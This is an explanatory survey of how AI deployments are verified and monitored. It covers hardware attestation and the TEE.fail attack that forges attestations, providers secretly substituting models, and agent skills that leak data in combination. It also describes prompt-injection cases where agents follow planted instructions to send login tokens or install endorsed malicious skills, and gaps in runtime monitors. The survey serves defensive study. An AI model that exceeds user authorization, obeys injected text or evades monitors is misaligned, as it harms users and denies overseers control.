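| Did the agreed test produce this score? | Yes |
| Was it a good test? | No |
| Does the model behave differently when it sees a secret trigger? | No |
| Did the test use the same system prompt as the service? | Only if the enclave's measured software includes the prompt |
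| Are the connected tools safe? | No |

The test data are secret, so the hospital sees only their digest and has to rely on the auditor and the regulator to ensure the data's quality. A test of 500 polite questions about painkillers would produce a valid attestation and an excellent score. A model with a backdoor would also receive both, unless one of the questions contained the trigger.

It is harder to say where the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, fits in this scheme. In the published design, the user's text goes straight into the enclave. In practice, a nurse would type into a hospital application, which would add its instructions before sending everything on. The attestation would correctly record the combined text, but it would go to the application, and the nurse would never see it. Grok's failure fits this pattern. xAI said the fault lay upstream of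 the model, so an enclave around the model alone could have attested every offensive reply as a genuine answer from the expected weights.

A developer can fix this by moving the code that assembles the prompt into the enclave and running the test on the complete package. Any edit to the instructions then changes the digest and invalidates the old test result, so somebody has to decide which edits need a new test. Tools are harder to move into the enclave. If Heron can search the web, its answers depend on pages that other people can change without altering any digest in the record.

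As an optional step in the design, the enclave can compress a model and attest that the small version came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could then serve the full model and present the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. But a dishonest developer can make the two versions behave differently, so a regulator should accept a score only for the exact version in service.

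### TEE.fail and the operator with a soldering iron

All of this depends on the secret key inside the chip. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed in *TEE.fail* a way to extract it. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. They built the device for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. An earlier estimate for this kind of equipment was about $170,000.

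The recordings are useful because the encryption has a weakness, which is that writing the same data to the same place in memory produces the same encrypted value. Someone who has learned what a few encrypted values stand for can recognise them when they appear again. While the processor signs an attestation, it looks up entries in a table, and the next piece of the secret key determines which entry it needs. By recognising the entries, the researchers recovered the key piece by piece from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date.

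The researchers used the stolen key to forge attestations and ran GPU workloads, including a front end for a language model, without any protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation checks. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on a protected virtual machine on the processor, so forging the processor's attestation undermines the GPU's too. PAL*M's training records rely on the same combination of hardware, so they are also exposed to this attack.

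In Heron's case, Larkfield could test the honest model in a real enclave and publish a genuine result. It could then answer customers from an ordinary server with a cheaper model and sign a forged record for each answer, and the hospital's checks would all succeed.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research doesn't change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it could not repair the encryption in existing processors with an update.

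The chip makers' position is defensible for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company wants protection from hackers and from the cloud's software, and can trust the company to guard its buildings. In an audit, however, the party that controls the building may be the one under suspicion. A regulator should worry most when an AI developer runs its models in its own data centre and offers attestations as evidence about its own conduct. A developer that rents its servers would need help from the cloud company's staff to attack the machines physically.

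Renting does not solve the problem on its own, because a key stolen from one server works anywhere. A developer could buy a suitable server, extract its key, and use it to sign records for software that runs somewhere else. An overseer who accepts an attestation from any genuine Intel chip would accept these records too. Chuang and colleagues describe two countermeasures that some blockchain projects have begun to adopt: checking that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, and accepting attestations only from a list of processors in known locations. Both would help, but inspectors would then have to vouch for the buildings.

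The researchers attacked Intel and AMD hardware and reported nothing about Amazon's Nitro system, which the audit prototype used. Nitro users have to trust Amazon anyway, because it supplies the protected hardware and operates the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues say their design resists physical attackers and would also work on Intel's and AMD's systems, but on those systems it would not resist this attacker.

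### Proving an answer with mathematics

A provider can avoid relying on hardware secrets by proving the computation itself. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype built with outside researchers. The provider first publishes a short value that commits it to specific model weights. With each answer, it can supply a zkSNARK, a proof that lets the user check a computation's result without repeating it. Physically tampering with a chip does not help forge this proof, because the proof's security does not depend on a secret key stored there.

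The obstacle is cost. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Few customers would pay that for every answer, but they may not need to. If a provider had to commit to its answers first and then prove a random 1% of them on demand, an overhead of 80 times would add about 80% to the average cost. A provider that had used a cheaper model for one answer in ten would have a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, about 0.5%, of passing 50 such checks.

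The proof shows that an answer came from the committed weights, but it does not show whether anyone evaluated them. An evaluator would have to test the model behind the same commitment. The gaps concerning test quality and tools would be the same as with an enclave.

### How often do providers substitute models?

The temptation to substitute another model is strongest for resellers, who buy or claim to buy access to a model and sell it on. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers don't sell them, often at a discount. It identified 17 of these services and found them in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time the paper was written.

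The team audited three of the services in depth, testing 24 combinations of service and model. They identified each model by fingerprinting, which compares its answers to specially designed questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed this test, and three more were suspiciously far from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82%, while the versions sold by the three services scored about 37%.

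Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match with another model supports the suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that an unstable service can also give bad answers. They chose the three services partly for their popularity and don't extend the results to the other 14. Even so, a drop from 84% to 37% would matter to a hospital whatever the cause.

The study also shows that an evaluation can test the wrong model from the start. The harmfulness scores of the unofficial services, or shadow APIs, ranged from slightly below the official model's to almost twice as high. A researcher who tested "Gemini" through one of them could publish a safety result for Gemini that came from a different model. Of 92 research projects in the team's starting sample that used language models through an online service, 21 used at least one shadow API.

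A more careful cheat would substitute only some of the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for this by measuring how surprising each answer is to the model the provider claims to run. If that model gives a token (a word or part of a word) the probability q, the token's surprise is s = −log q. For an answer with several tokens, the score is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

where H and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprise that the claimed model would expect at that point.

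For example, suppose the claimed model chooses a common word 90% of the time and a rare one 10%. In a 25-word answer, it would use 2.5 rare words on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. An answer with 3 rare words scores z = 0.33, which is ordinary. An answer with 10 scores z = 5 and probably came from another model.

Honest providers complicate this because they run the same model with different settings. A higher "temperature", for example, makes a model choose rare words more often, which raises the scores of all the answers. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the scores balance out around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if this count is higher than the genuine model normally produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With 200 answers, the limit was between 5 and 8.

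The team tested the method by mixing answers from substitute models into answers from the claimed one. With one answer in ten coming from a substitute, the detection rates included these:

| Claimed model | Substitute | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short answers | Cheaper Gemma model | 89% | 100% |
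| Qwen3.8-27B, long answers | Previous Qwen release, outside provider | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | Previous Qwen release, outside provider | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long answers | Previous Qwen release, developer's platform | 0% | 0% |

With 200 requests, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations tested. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary honest services. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same conditions, detected nothing at this substitution rate.

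This test is cheap enough for a hospital's IT department to run every week and repeat after each alarm. But the last row of the table shows a gap in what it detects, and a provider could look for substitutes that exploit that gap. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights. The shadow services mostly imitate closed models, so in those cases only the model's developer could run the audit.

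An overseer should also read the results differently from a customer who only wants value for money. One honest service added its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Mei and colleagues set this service apart from the ordinary ones because it did run the advertised model, but an overseer checking whether the evaluated system is still in place would want to detect an unannounced system prompt. The method also treats compressed weights as legitimate and almost never flagged the three Qwen services with 4-bit weights, so it would probably miss a provider who replaced the tested version of a model with a compressed one.

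### Assessors inside the company

Statistical audits examine only a model's answers, and attestations cover only what somebody decided to measure. A person inside the company can ask about the rest. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late and too narrow. Many risks depend on the procedures and controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs, and some arise while the company is using the model internally before release.

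On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it lets outsiders review the material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions.

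One of the first results of this access is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines Anthropic's own account of the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have struggled to reach the second conclusion.

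In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and it lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR on the substance, much as the hospital has to trust an auditor whose test questions are secret.

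OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but argues that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

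Two of the assessors have described their tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four months of work by six people on whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

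Transluce's review addresses whether the tests are any good, which no attestation can establish. But a favourable report would apply only within the agreed scope, as with a company's security certificate. Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, which should help readers see where that scope ends.

Neither task includes the service that customers use. An assessor with the right access could check that service without enclaves or new cryptography by comparing the digests of the weights and system prompt in the evaluation records with those on the production servers. The assessor would have to repeat the comparison at unannounced times, because the company could change the weights or the prompt the next day.

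## Agent skills that pass scanning one at a time

Even if a hospital knows which model and system prompt it is using, installing a skill can change the system. An agent skill is a package of instructions, scripts and reference files that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task, such as sorting expenses or posting messages. Marketplaces usually scan skills one at a time, but an agent uses them together, so two skills that each pass a safety rule can break it when combined. A skill that passed its scan can also rely on a web page that somebody changes later.

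### How agents load skills and marketplaces scan them

A skill's main file contains a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary language. The agent always keeps the names and descriptions of its skills in its context. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, using whatever access to files, programs and the internet the user has given it. It can pass one skill's output to another through a shared file or through the conversation.

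A skill can list the tools it needs, but *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this list does not restrict the skill. The agent's own permission settings determine what the skill can do. If a user has told the agent to always allow a certain command, a newly installed skill can make the agent run that command without asking the user.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, checks skills before listing them. One tool searches the code and text for risky patterns. VirusTotal checks the files with about 70 antivirus and reputation services. NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses the skill's instructions and declared abilities. A language model then weighs the results, gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious, and writes a "skill card", the equivalent of a model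 card. When the paper was written, ClawHub planned to add signatures but had not yet done so.

On 31 May 2026, ClawHub listed 206 of 67,453 skills as "malicious" and 25,504 as "suspicious". The three tools look for different things, and only 468 skills were flagged by all three. Researchers have found marketplace scanners unreliable, and *Context Matters* (2026) treats their results as alerts rather than verdicts.

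### Two skills and one rule

Even a perfect scanner would miss some dangers if it looked at each skill separately. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured this with a tool, SkillReact. It labels each skill with any of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network or starting programs, and checks for ten forbidden combinations. One is reading files and sending data out, which together make it possible to leak a private file.

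Let C(X) be the capabilities of X, where X is either one skill or a set of installed skills. The rule flags X if

{read files, send data} ⊆ C(X).

One of the paper's examples pairs an expense reader with a productivity skill:

| What the rule examines | Capabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expense reader | Read files | Passes |
| Productivity skill | Send data | Passes |
| Both skills, installed together | Read files, send data | Breaks the rule |

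This is the same failure as with the two note-handling tools described at the start, but here the skills come from a real marketplace. The researchers took 1,520 skills from ClawHub and formed every pair of those that passed scanning individually.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 1,520 | |
| Skills that passed alone | 651 | 42.8% of skills |
| Pairs of those skills | 211,575 | |
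| Pairs that broke a rule | 47,075 | 22.25% of pairs |
| Pairs with a real risk (estimate) | About 8,600 | 4.05% of pairs |

The last two rows differ so much because SkillReact detects capabilities by searching for text patterns. A sentence such as "no API keys needed" can cause it to mark a skill as handling keys. Wang and colleagues checked 200 flags, 20 for each forbidden combination, to find out how many were justified. Two language models assessed the flags first, then a person made the final decisions and confirmed 39. After weighting by how common each combination was, the team estimates that 18.2% of all flags point to a real risk (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). The person confirmed only 2 of the 20 flags for the most common combination, reading files and sending data.

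The estimate depends on one person, who saw the models' opinions before deciding and never overruled them when they agreed. The figure of 4.05% also assumes that if a pair has several flags, they are either all justified or all unjustified. Without this assumption, the same data give an upper bound of 6.78% on the share of risky pairs.

Suppose someone installs ten of the 651 skills at random, which makes 45 pairs. On average, SkillReact would flag ten of those pairs, and about two of the flagged pairs would be real risks. A user who investigated a few flags and found nothing might well ignore the rest.

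The table also shows that 869 skills, or 57.2%, broke a rule on their own. A marketplace that enforced these rules would have to reject more than half its skills. Without enforcement, five skills chosen at random would include at least one that broke a rule about 99% of the time, so most users would have a forbidden combination before any two skills interacted. Dangerous pairs therefore matter most where somebody already enforces strict limits on single skills.

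### Did agents use the combination?

A pair of skills only makes a harmful action possible, but the agent still has to take it. Wang and colleagues gave three of Anthropic's models the text of real skill pairs, explicitly asked them to download a script and run it, and recorded which commands they issued. In nine trials per model, Haiku 4.5 issued the whole sequence every time, Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Six models from other companies complied fully in anywhere from one to all nine trials.

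A further experiment suggests that the skills had little to do with the models' compliance. The team gave the six other models the same request and varied which skills were installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with the dangerous pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills. These trials show whether a model obeys a user who openly asks for something dangerous, but they provide no evidence that installing the dangerous pair makes this more likely.

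A more realistic danger is that an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads. In 27 early SkillReact trials with planted instructions, the models never attempted the forbidden action, but those trials used only outline descriptions of the skills. Gandhi and colleagues later tested two pairs of real skills, each with a complete attack in a sandbox (an isolated test environment).

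The first pair was a skill that searches the agent's past conversations and one that posts to Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker hid an instruction in a web page that the agent read in an earlier session, and the agent found the instruction again when it searched its history. The second pair was a skill that monitors news feeds and one that tests login connections. An item in a feed tricked the agent into "testing" a connection to the attacker's server, which sent the user's login token there.

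| Pair | GPT-5.2-Codex | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history and Slack | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| News feed and login test | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The attacks worked in 20 of 48 runs, although the agents had no reason to do what the attacker wanted. For the Slack pair, the comparison runs removed the planted instruction but kept both skills, so they show that the instruction caused the leak, but not whether an agent without the Slack skill would have found another way to send the data.

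### SCR-Bench and its three risks

Besides adding capabilities to a shared session, a skill can produce output that influences how the agent uses the next skill. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCR-Bench to test what happens in such cases. The tests run in simulated environments with mock files, services and approvals. A trial counts as harmful only if the agent changes something in the environment, such as by installing a harmful skill, and not if it only talks about doing so.

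| Risk | Models | Harm in the comparison condition | Harm with skills combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined capabilities | 9 | 0% to 1.4% | 33.6% |
| One skill vouching for another | 5 | 1.1% | 83.9% |
| Confused authorization | 10 | 15.7% | 34.0% |

The test of combined capabilities has 150 pairs of skills. In each pair, one skill finds targets and the other acts on them. For example, one might list a hospital's files, and the other might change who can open them. The agent receives an ordinary task that doesn't tell it to combine the skills harmfully. A trial counts as harmful only if the second skill acts on a target the first one found. This excludes coincidences, but it also makes a low rate of harm for either skill alone almost inevitable, since neither can complete both steps.

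DeepSeek-V4 completed the harmful sequence in 91.5% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, GPT-5.4 in 4.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. The same pair of skills can thus be dangerous with one model and nearly harmless with another, so a marketplace can't determine for every user whether the pair is safe.

Authorization becomes confused when an agent treats advice as permission. In this test, the agent had to decide whether to approve risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and staffing. On average, the models approved 15.7% of requests when given unrelated background text, 27.0% when given an ordinary description of a related task, and 34.0% when an advisory skill also gave a favourable assessment that stopped short of formal permission. Xie and colleagues report the first increase as 71.8% in relative terms, which is a rise of 11.3 percentage points.

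More than half of the total increase therefore came from related background text, before any skill gave advice. In a smaller set of 52 cases, an adviser that reported only plain findings raised approvals from 14.6% to 18.4%, while the related task description raised them to 35.1%. Confused authorization is a real weakness in these models, but combining skills only partly explains it.

### When one skill vouches for another

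Vouching had by far the largest effect. Each of five models received 401 requests to install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace. In one condition the request came with no recommendation, and in the other a security or review skill had first assessed the harmful skill favourably.

| Model | Harmful installations, no endorsement | Harmful installations, with endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
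| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.5% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The models were able to refuse, since four of them never installed a harmful skill without an endorsement. Opus 4.5 never combined capabilities harmfully when it had an ordinary task, yet it installed every harmful skill that came with an endorsement.

The review skill itself does nothing harmful. It reads something and writes an opinion, so a marketplace scanner would have good reason to pass it. That scan shows that the reviewer contains no malware, but not that its opinions are correct, and it doesn't cover the new skill. The agent still trusts the new skill because it trusts the reviewer, even though perhaps nobody has checked the new skill.

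An honest reviewer can do harm in this way too. Suppose a hospital adds a review skill that catches two out of every three malicious skills, and its agent behaves like the average model in the experiment. The agent installs 83.9% of the malicious skills that the reviewer wrongly approves. If it installs the rest at the usual rate of 1.1%, the overall rate is

⅓ × 83.9% + ⅔ × 1.1% ≈ 29%.

Without the reviewer, the rate would have been 1.1%. Although the reviewer is a fairly good check, the hospital's agent now installs far more malware because it stops being careful whenever the reviewer approves. This calculation leaves out the reviewer's benefits. The experiment counted only harmful installations, so the agents may also have been refusing many useful skills, and a reviewer could help with those.

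The endorsement in these tests is also much weaker evidence than a signed certificate, because it is just text in the conversation and nothing ties it to a particular version of the new skill. The hospital could require a signed review that includes the skill's digest, and have the installation program check it instead of the language model. That would stop an agent from accepting a forged review or applying a real one to the wrong file. It would not catch a reviewer's mistakes, so the hospital would still need to know how often reviewers make them.

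### A page that changed after the scan

In June 2026, the security company AIR described an experiment in which several trust signals made an untrustworthy skill look trustworthy. The account below comes from The Hacker News.

1. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which claimed to build web pages with Stitch, a design tool from Google.
2. It submitted the skill to a collection on GitHub that had about 36,000 stars, the site's measure of popularity. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill appeared to share the collection's stars.
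3. The skill told agents to install some software by following the instructions on an outside web page. AIR controlled the address, which at first led to Google's genuine instructions.
4. Every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill as safe. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
5. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

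AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed this figure. AIR is launching a managed marketplace for skills, so it benefits if people distrust existing ones.

Independent evidence indicates that at least one scanner was wrong. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit from 23 April displayed on the marketplace skills.sh, rates the skill as safe. The audit identified the outside page but described AIR's address as "the vendor's domain" and the download as a standard setup procedure. Tessl's *brand-landingpage*, a listing on another marketplace, also reports that a skill of that name passed its security scan with no findings.

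The scanners could have assessed the address better, but they could not have read a page that AIR had not yet written. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes tying a skill's test results to its digest, so that any edit invalidates them. This would catch edits made after testing, but AIR wrote the page later without changing the skill, so the digest would have stayed the same.

A marketplace could require authors to include all instructions in the package, or to list the digest of every outside page. An agent that compared digests would have refused AIR's new page. Digest checks also reject harmless corrections, so including the instructions is probably more practical. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* notes that Anthropic's documentation already warns about skills that fetch outside pages, because the content can change after vetting.

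### Comparing what skills declare with what they do

Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* presents a more systematic way to examine a skill, called behavioural integrity verification. It compares what a skill says it does with what its code and instructions would make an agent do. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, give the details. Programs and a language model translate both sides into a common list of 29 capabilities. If D is the set of declared capabilities and A the set of actual ones, the method looks for

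undisclosed capabilities = A − D, and unused declarations = D − A.

For example, a weather skill might declare that it uses the network, but its code also reads saved passwords. Reading passwords is then in A but not in D. The method also traces sequences of actions inside a skill, such as reading a password, encoding it and sending it away.

Of 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw marketplace, 80.0% had at least one mismatch. The researchers' classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversights, such as poor documentation, and 18.9% to malicious intent, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack. Wu and colleagues found suspected multi-step attacks in 5.0% of the skills, but these are candidates for review because nobody ran the skills to confirm them.

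On a test set of 906 skills, a detector built on this method caught 92.8% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. Most of the malicious skills were synthetic attacks that the team had generated. The test set also contained 44 pieces of real malware, and the detector caught 28 of them, or 64%, which is about as good as the imaginary reviewer in the hospital's example. A language model that read the skills without the structured comparison caught 14. In the part of the test with real malware, 10 of the detector's 38 alarms were false.

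The method would not catch the expense reader and the productivity skill. If the first declares that it reads files and the second declares that it sends data, both declarations are true, so A = D for each. But comparing A with D could help a scanner that checks pairs of skills. SkillReact raised many false alarms because its text patterns misjudged what a skill can do, and a better list of capabilities would remove some of them.

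### Scanning the installed set

In October 2026, Gandhi and colleagues presented a scanner that looks for weaknesses both in single skills and in combinations of skills. When a user wants to add a skill, the scanner examines the new skill together with those already installed, in four main steps.

1. It analyses each skill's code and instructions.
2. It draws a graph in which an arrow from one skill to another means that the second could use something the first produces, such as a file or a value.
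3. It searches the graph for dangerous paths, for example from a skill that reads private data to one that sends data out. A language model can suggest further arrows where the agent itself would carry the information.
4. A second check by a language model rejects any path without quoted evidence from the skills' files for each step.

One of the paper's examples combines a backup skill with a debugging skill. The first copies passwords and keys into a shared folder. The second uploads recent files from that folder, which it treats as error reports, to a public site. SkillReact would flag any skill that reads files alongside any that sends data, but this scanner also checks whether data can get from one to the other.

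In a test on 5,520 individual skills, the scanner caught 95.05% of the malicious or suspicious ones and wrongly flagged 7.06% of the normal ones. To test combinations of skills, the team adapted SCR-Bench and compared the scanner with other methods, including the existing tool SkillsGuard.

| Method | Risky sets caught, out of 668 | False alarms, out of 657 |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 665 | 9 |
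| SkillsGuard with a language model, most sensitive setting | 663 | 214 |
| SkillsGuard with text patterns | 551 | 71 |
| Language model alone | 657 | 362 |

The new scanner is clearly the best of these on this test. However, only 10 of the 657 harmless sets were pairs of ordinary skills, and the rest were the benchmark's own controls or mixtures of skills from unrelated cases. A real user's skills often share folders for good reasons, so the scanner might raise more false alarms on them.

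The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common risky sets are. About half the sets in this test were risky, so nearly every alarm was justified. If only one set in 100 were risky and the scanner performed equally well, about 58% of its alarms would be false. At one in 1,000, the figure would be 93%.

Risky sets may be that rare or rarer. When the team examined 1,587 skills from the 75 most popular GitHub repositories that contained any, it found two dangerous combinations, the Slack and news-feed pairs. At SkillReact's estimated rate of 4.05%, about 51,000 of the roughly 1.26 million possible pairs would be risky. The two studies used different collections, but their results probably differ mainly because they counted different things. SkillReact counts a pair if a harmful combination is plausible, while the newer scanner requires evidence of a complete path to an action that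 the user did not authorize. The newer scanner may also have missed some dangerous pairs, since nobody knows how many the collection contains.

The stricter definition is more useful for a user who has to act on each alarm. The looser one is better for deciding which permissions to restrict, because an attacker may find a path that the scanner doesn't detect. The newer scanner doesn't run the skills, so it can miss code that a skill downloads or assembles later. Finding that code would require watching the agent while it works.

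The scanner's rules count an instruction to obey an outside page as a weakness even if the page is harmless today, rightly, since the page can change. But they make an exception for code from a tool's official source. A language model that mistook AIR's address for the vendor's, as the April audit did, could have applied this exception and approved AIR's skill.

### Limiting what skills can do together

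An overseer can also restrict the installed set without proving that any skill is malicious. Wang and colleagues propose a check that runs whenever a new skill s is added to the installed set S. It looks for forbidden combinations in C(S) ∪ C(s) that were not already in C(S). It blocks the most serious ones, such as access to passwords together with sending data, and warns about others. On the 1,520 skills from ClawHub, the check took less than a millisecond per installation.

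This takes little compute because the check combines the capabilities of the whole set instead of testing every subset, and the number of subsets grows as quickly as it does with merged adapters. But it warns only about new combinations. Once a user has accepted one skill that reads files and another that sends data, the check doesn't flag any later skill that does either. A second mode lists each risky pair but produces many more warnings.

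Isolating skills from each other would make the warnings less important. An agent could keep skills from sharing data unless the user allows it, or ask for confirmation when data moves from a file-reading skill to an unrelated one that sends data out. It could also attach permissions to the data. If a private file may be read and summarised but not sent, a summary of it would carry the same limits, and the sending skill could not post it. The expense reader and the productivity skill would still work, but they could not leak the file together.

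Some proposals require less human control over more trusted skills. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) requires a person to approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill, and requires fewer approvals at higher levels of verification. At the highest level, a mathematical proof shows that the skill stays within its declared capabilities. The expense reader and the productivity skill could both have such proofs, and an agent that therefore asked for fewer approvals would have less protection against the two skills used together. The level of approval should therefore depend on the whole set of installed skills.

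In their Slack example, Gandhi and colleagues show how a limit can work without blocking everything. The original skill sent messages through general-purpose commands that the user had already allowed. The researchers recommended replacing it with Slack's own skill, which uses a separate tool with its own permission setting. This lets the user keep approving ordinary commands in advance while confirming each Slack message.

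The team tried its recommended fixes on 55 weaknesses, 53 in single skills and the two combinations. In 47 cases, the fix blocked the attack in all three attempts and the skills still worked normally. Six fixes gave only partial protection, and the researchers could not test the other two. They count a fix as partial if it only tells the agent to ask for confirmation, because a planted instruction could override it. A permission setting outside the language model avoids this problem, but the person approving the message still has to notice that it contains something private.

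## Runtime monitors that judge one step at a time

People who approve an agent's actions one after another eventually approve a bad one. Companies therefore increasingly give this job to a runtime monitor, a program that checks the agent's actions while it works and can stop it. Unlike a scan before installation, a monitor can catch problems that appear later, such as when a skill downloads new code or a web page changes. But a monitor that judges each step alone, or skips steps because they involve a trusted tool, can let harmful work through.

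### From the log to a person

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats the log of an agent's work as a list of messages, each with a sender, a recipient and content. The messages include the user's requests, the agent's replies and actions, and the results from tools. Three choices define a monitor: which part of the log it reads, how often it reads, and how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a set threshold.

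Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is a well-documented example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes these checks:

| Check | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Allow rules | The requested action | Let the action run without further checks |
| Injection probe | Results from tools, such as web pages | Add a warning to what the agent reads |
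| Fast filter | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Approve the action or pass it to the next check |
| Slower classifier | The same | Approve or block the action |
| Person | Further requests, after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Approve or refuse |

The filter and the classifier never receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. They don't receive tool results either, because an outsider could have planted instructions there. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material made them worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorized. But without it, if the agent cancels a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up.

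The allow rules exempt file searches, edits inside the project folder and anything the user has narrowly approved in advance. The classifier's default rules also let the agent install any package the project already lists as a dependency. These exemptions save time, and developers can review edits later. But the exemption for listed packages also covers malicious releases, such as those of TanStack in May 2026.

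On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that had overstepped the user's wishes. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

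People did much worse in a later experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Still, users in ordinary work approve 97% of requests, so human approval may be a weak last step in a pipeline.

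OpenAI monitors its internal agents in layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists activation probes, which read signals inside the model, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. No layer can catch activity that never enters the pipeline. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by METR in October, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the system's coverage. Reuters reports in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) that OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not evaluated the fixes.

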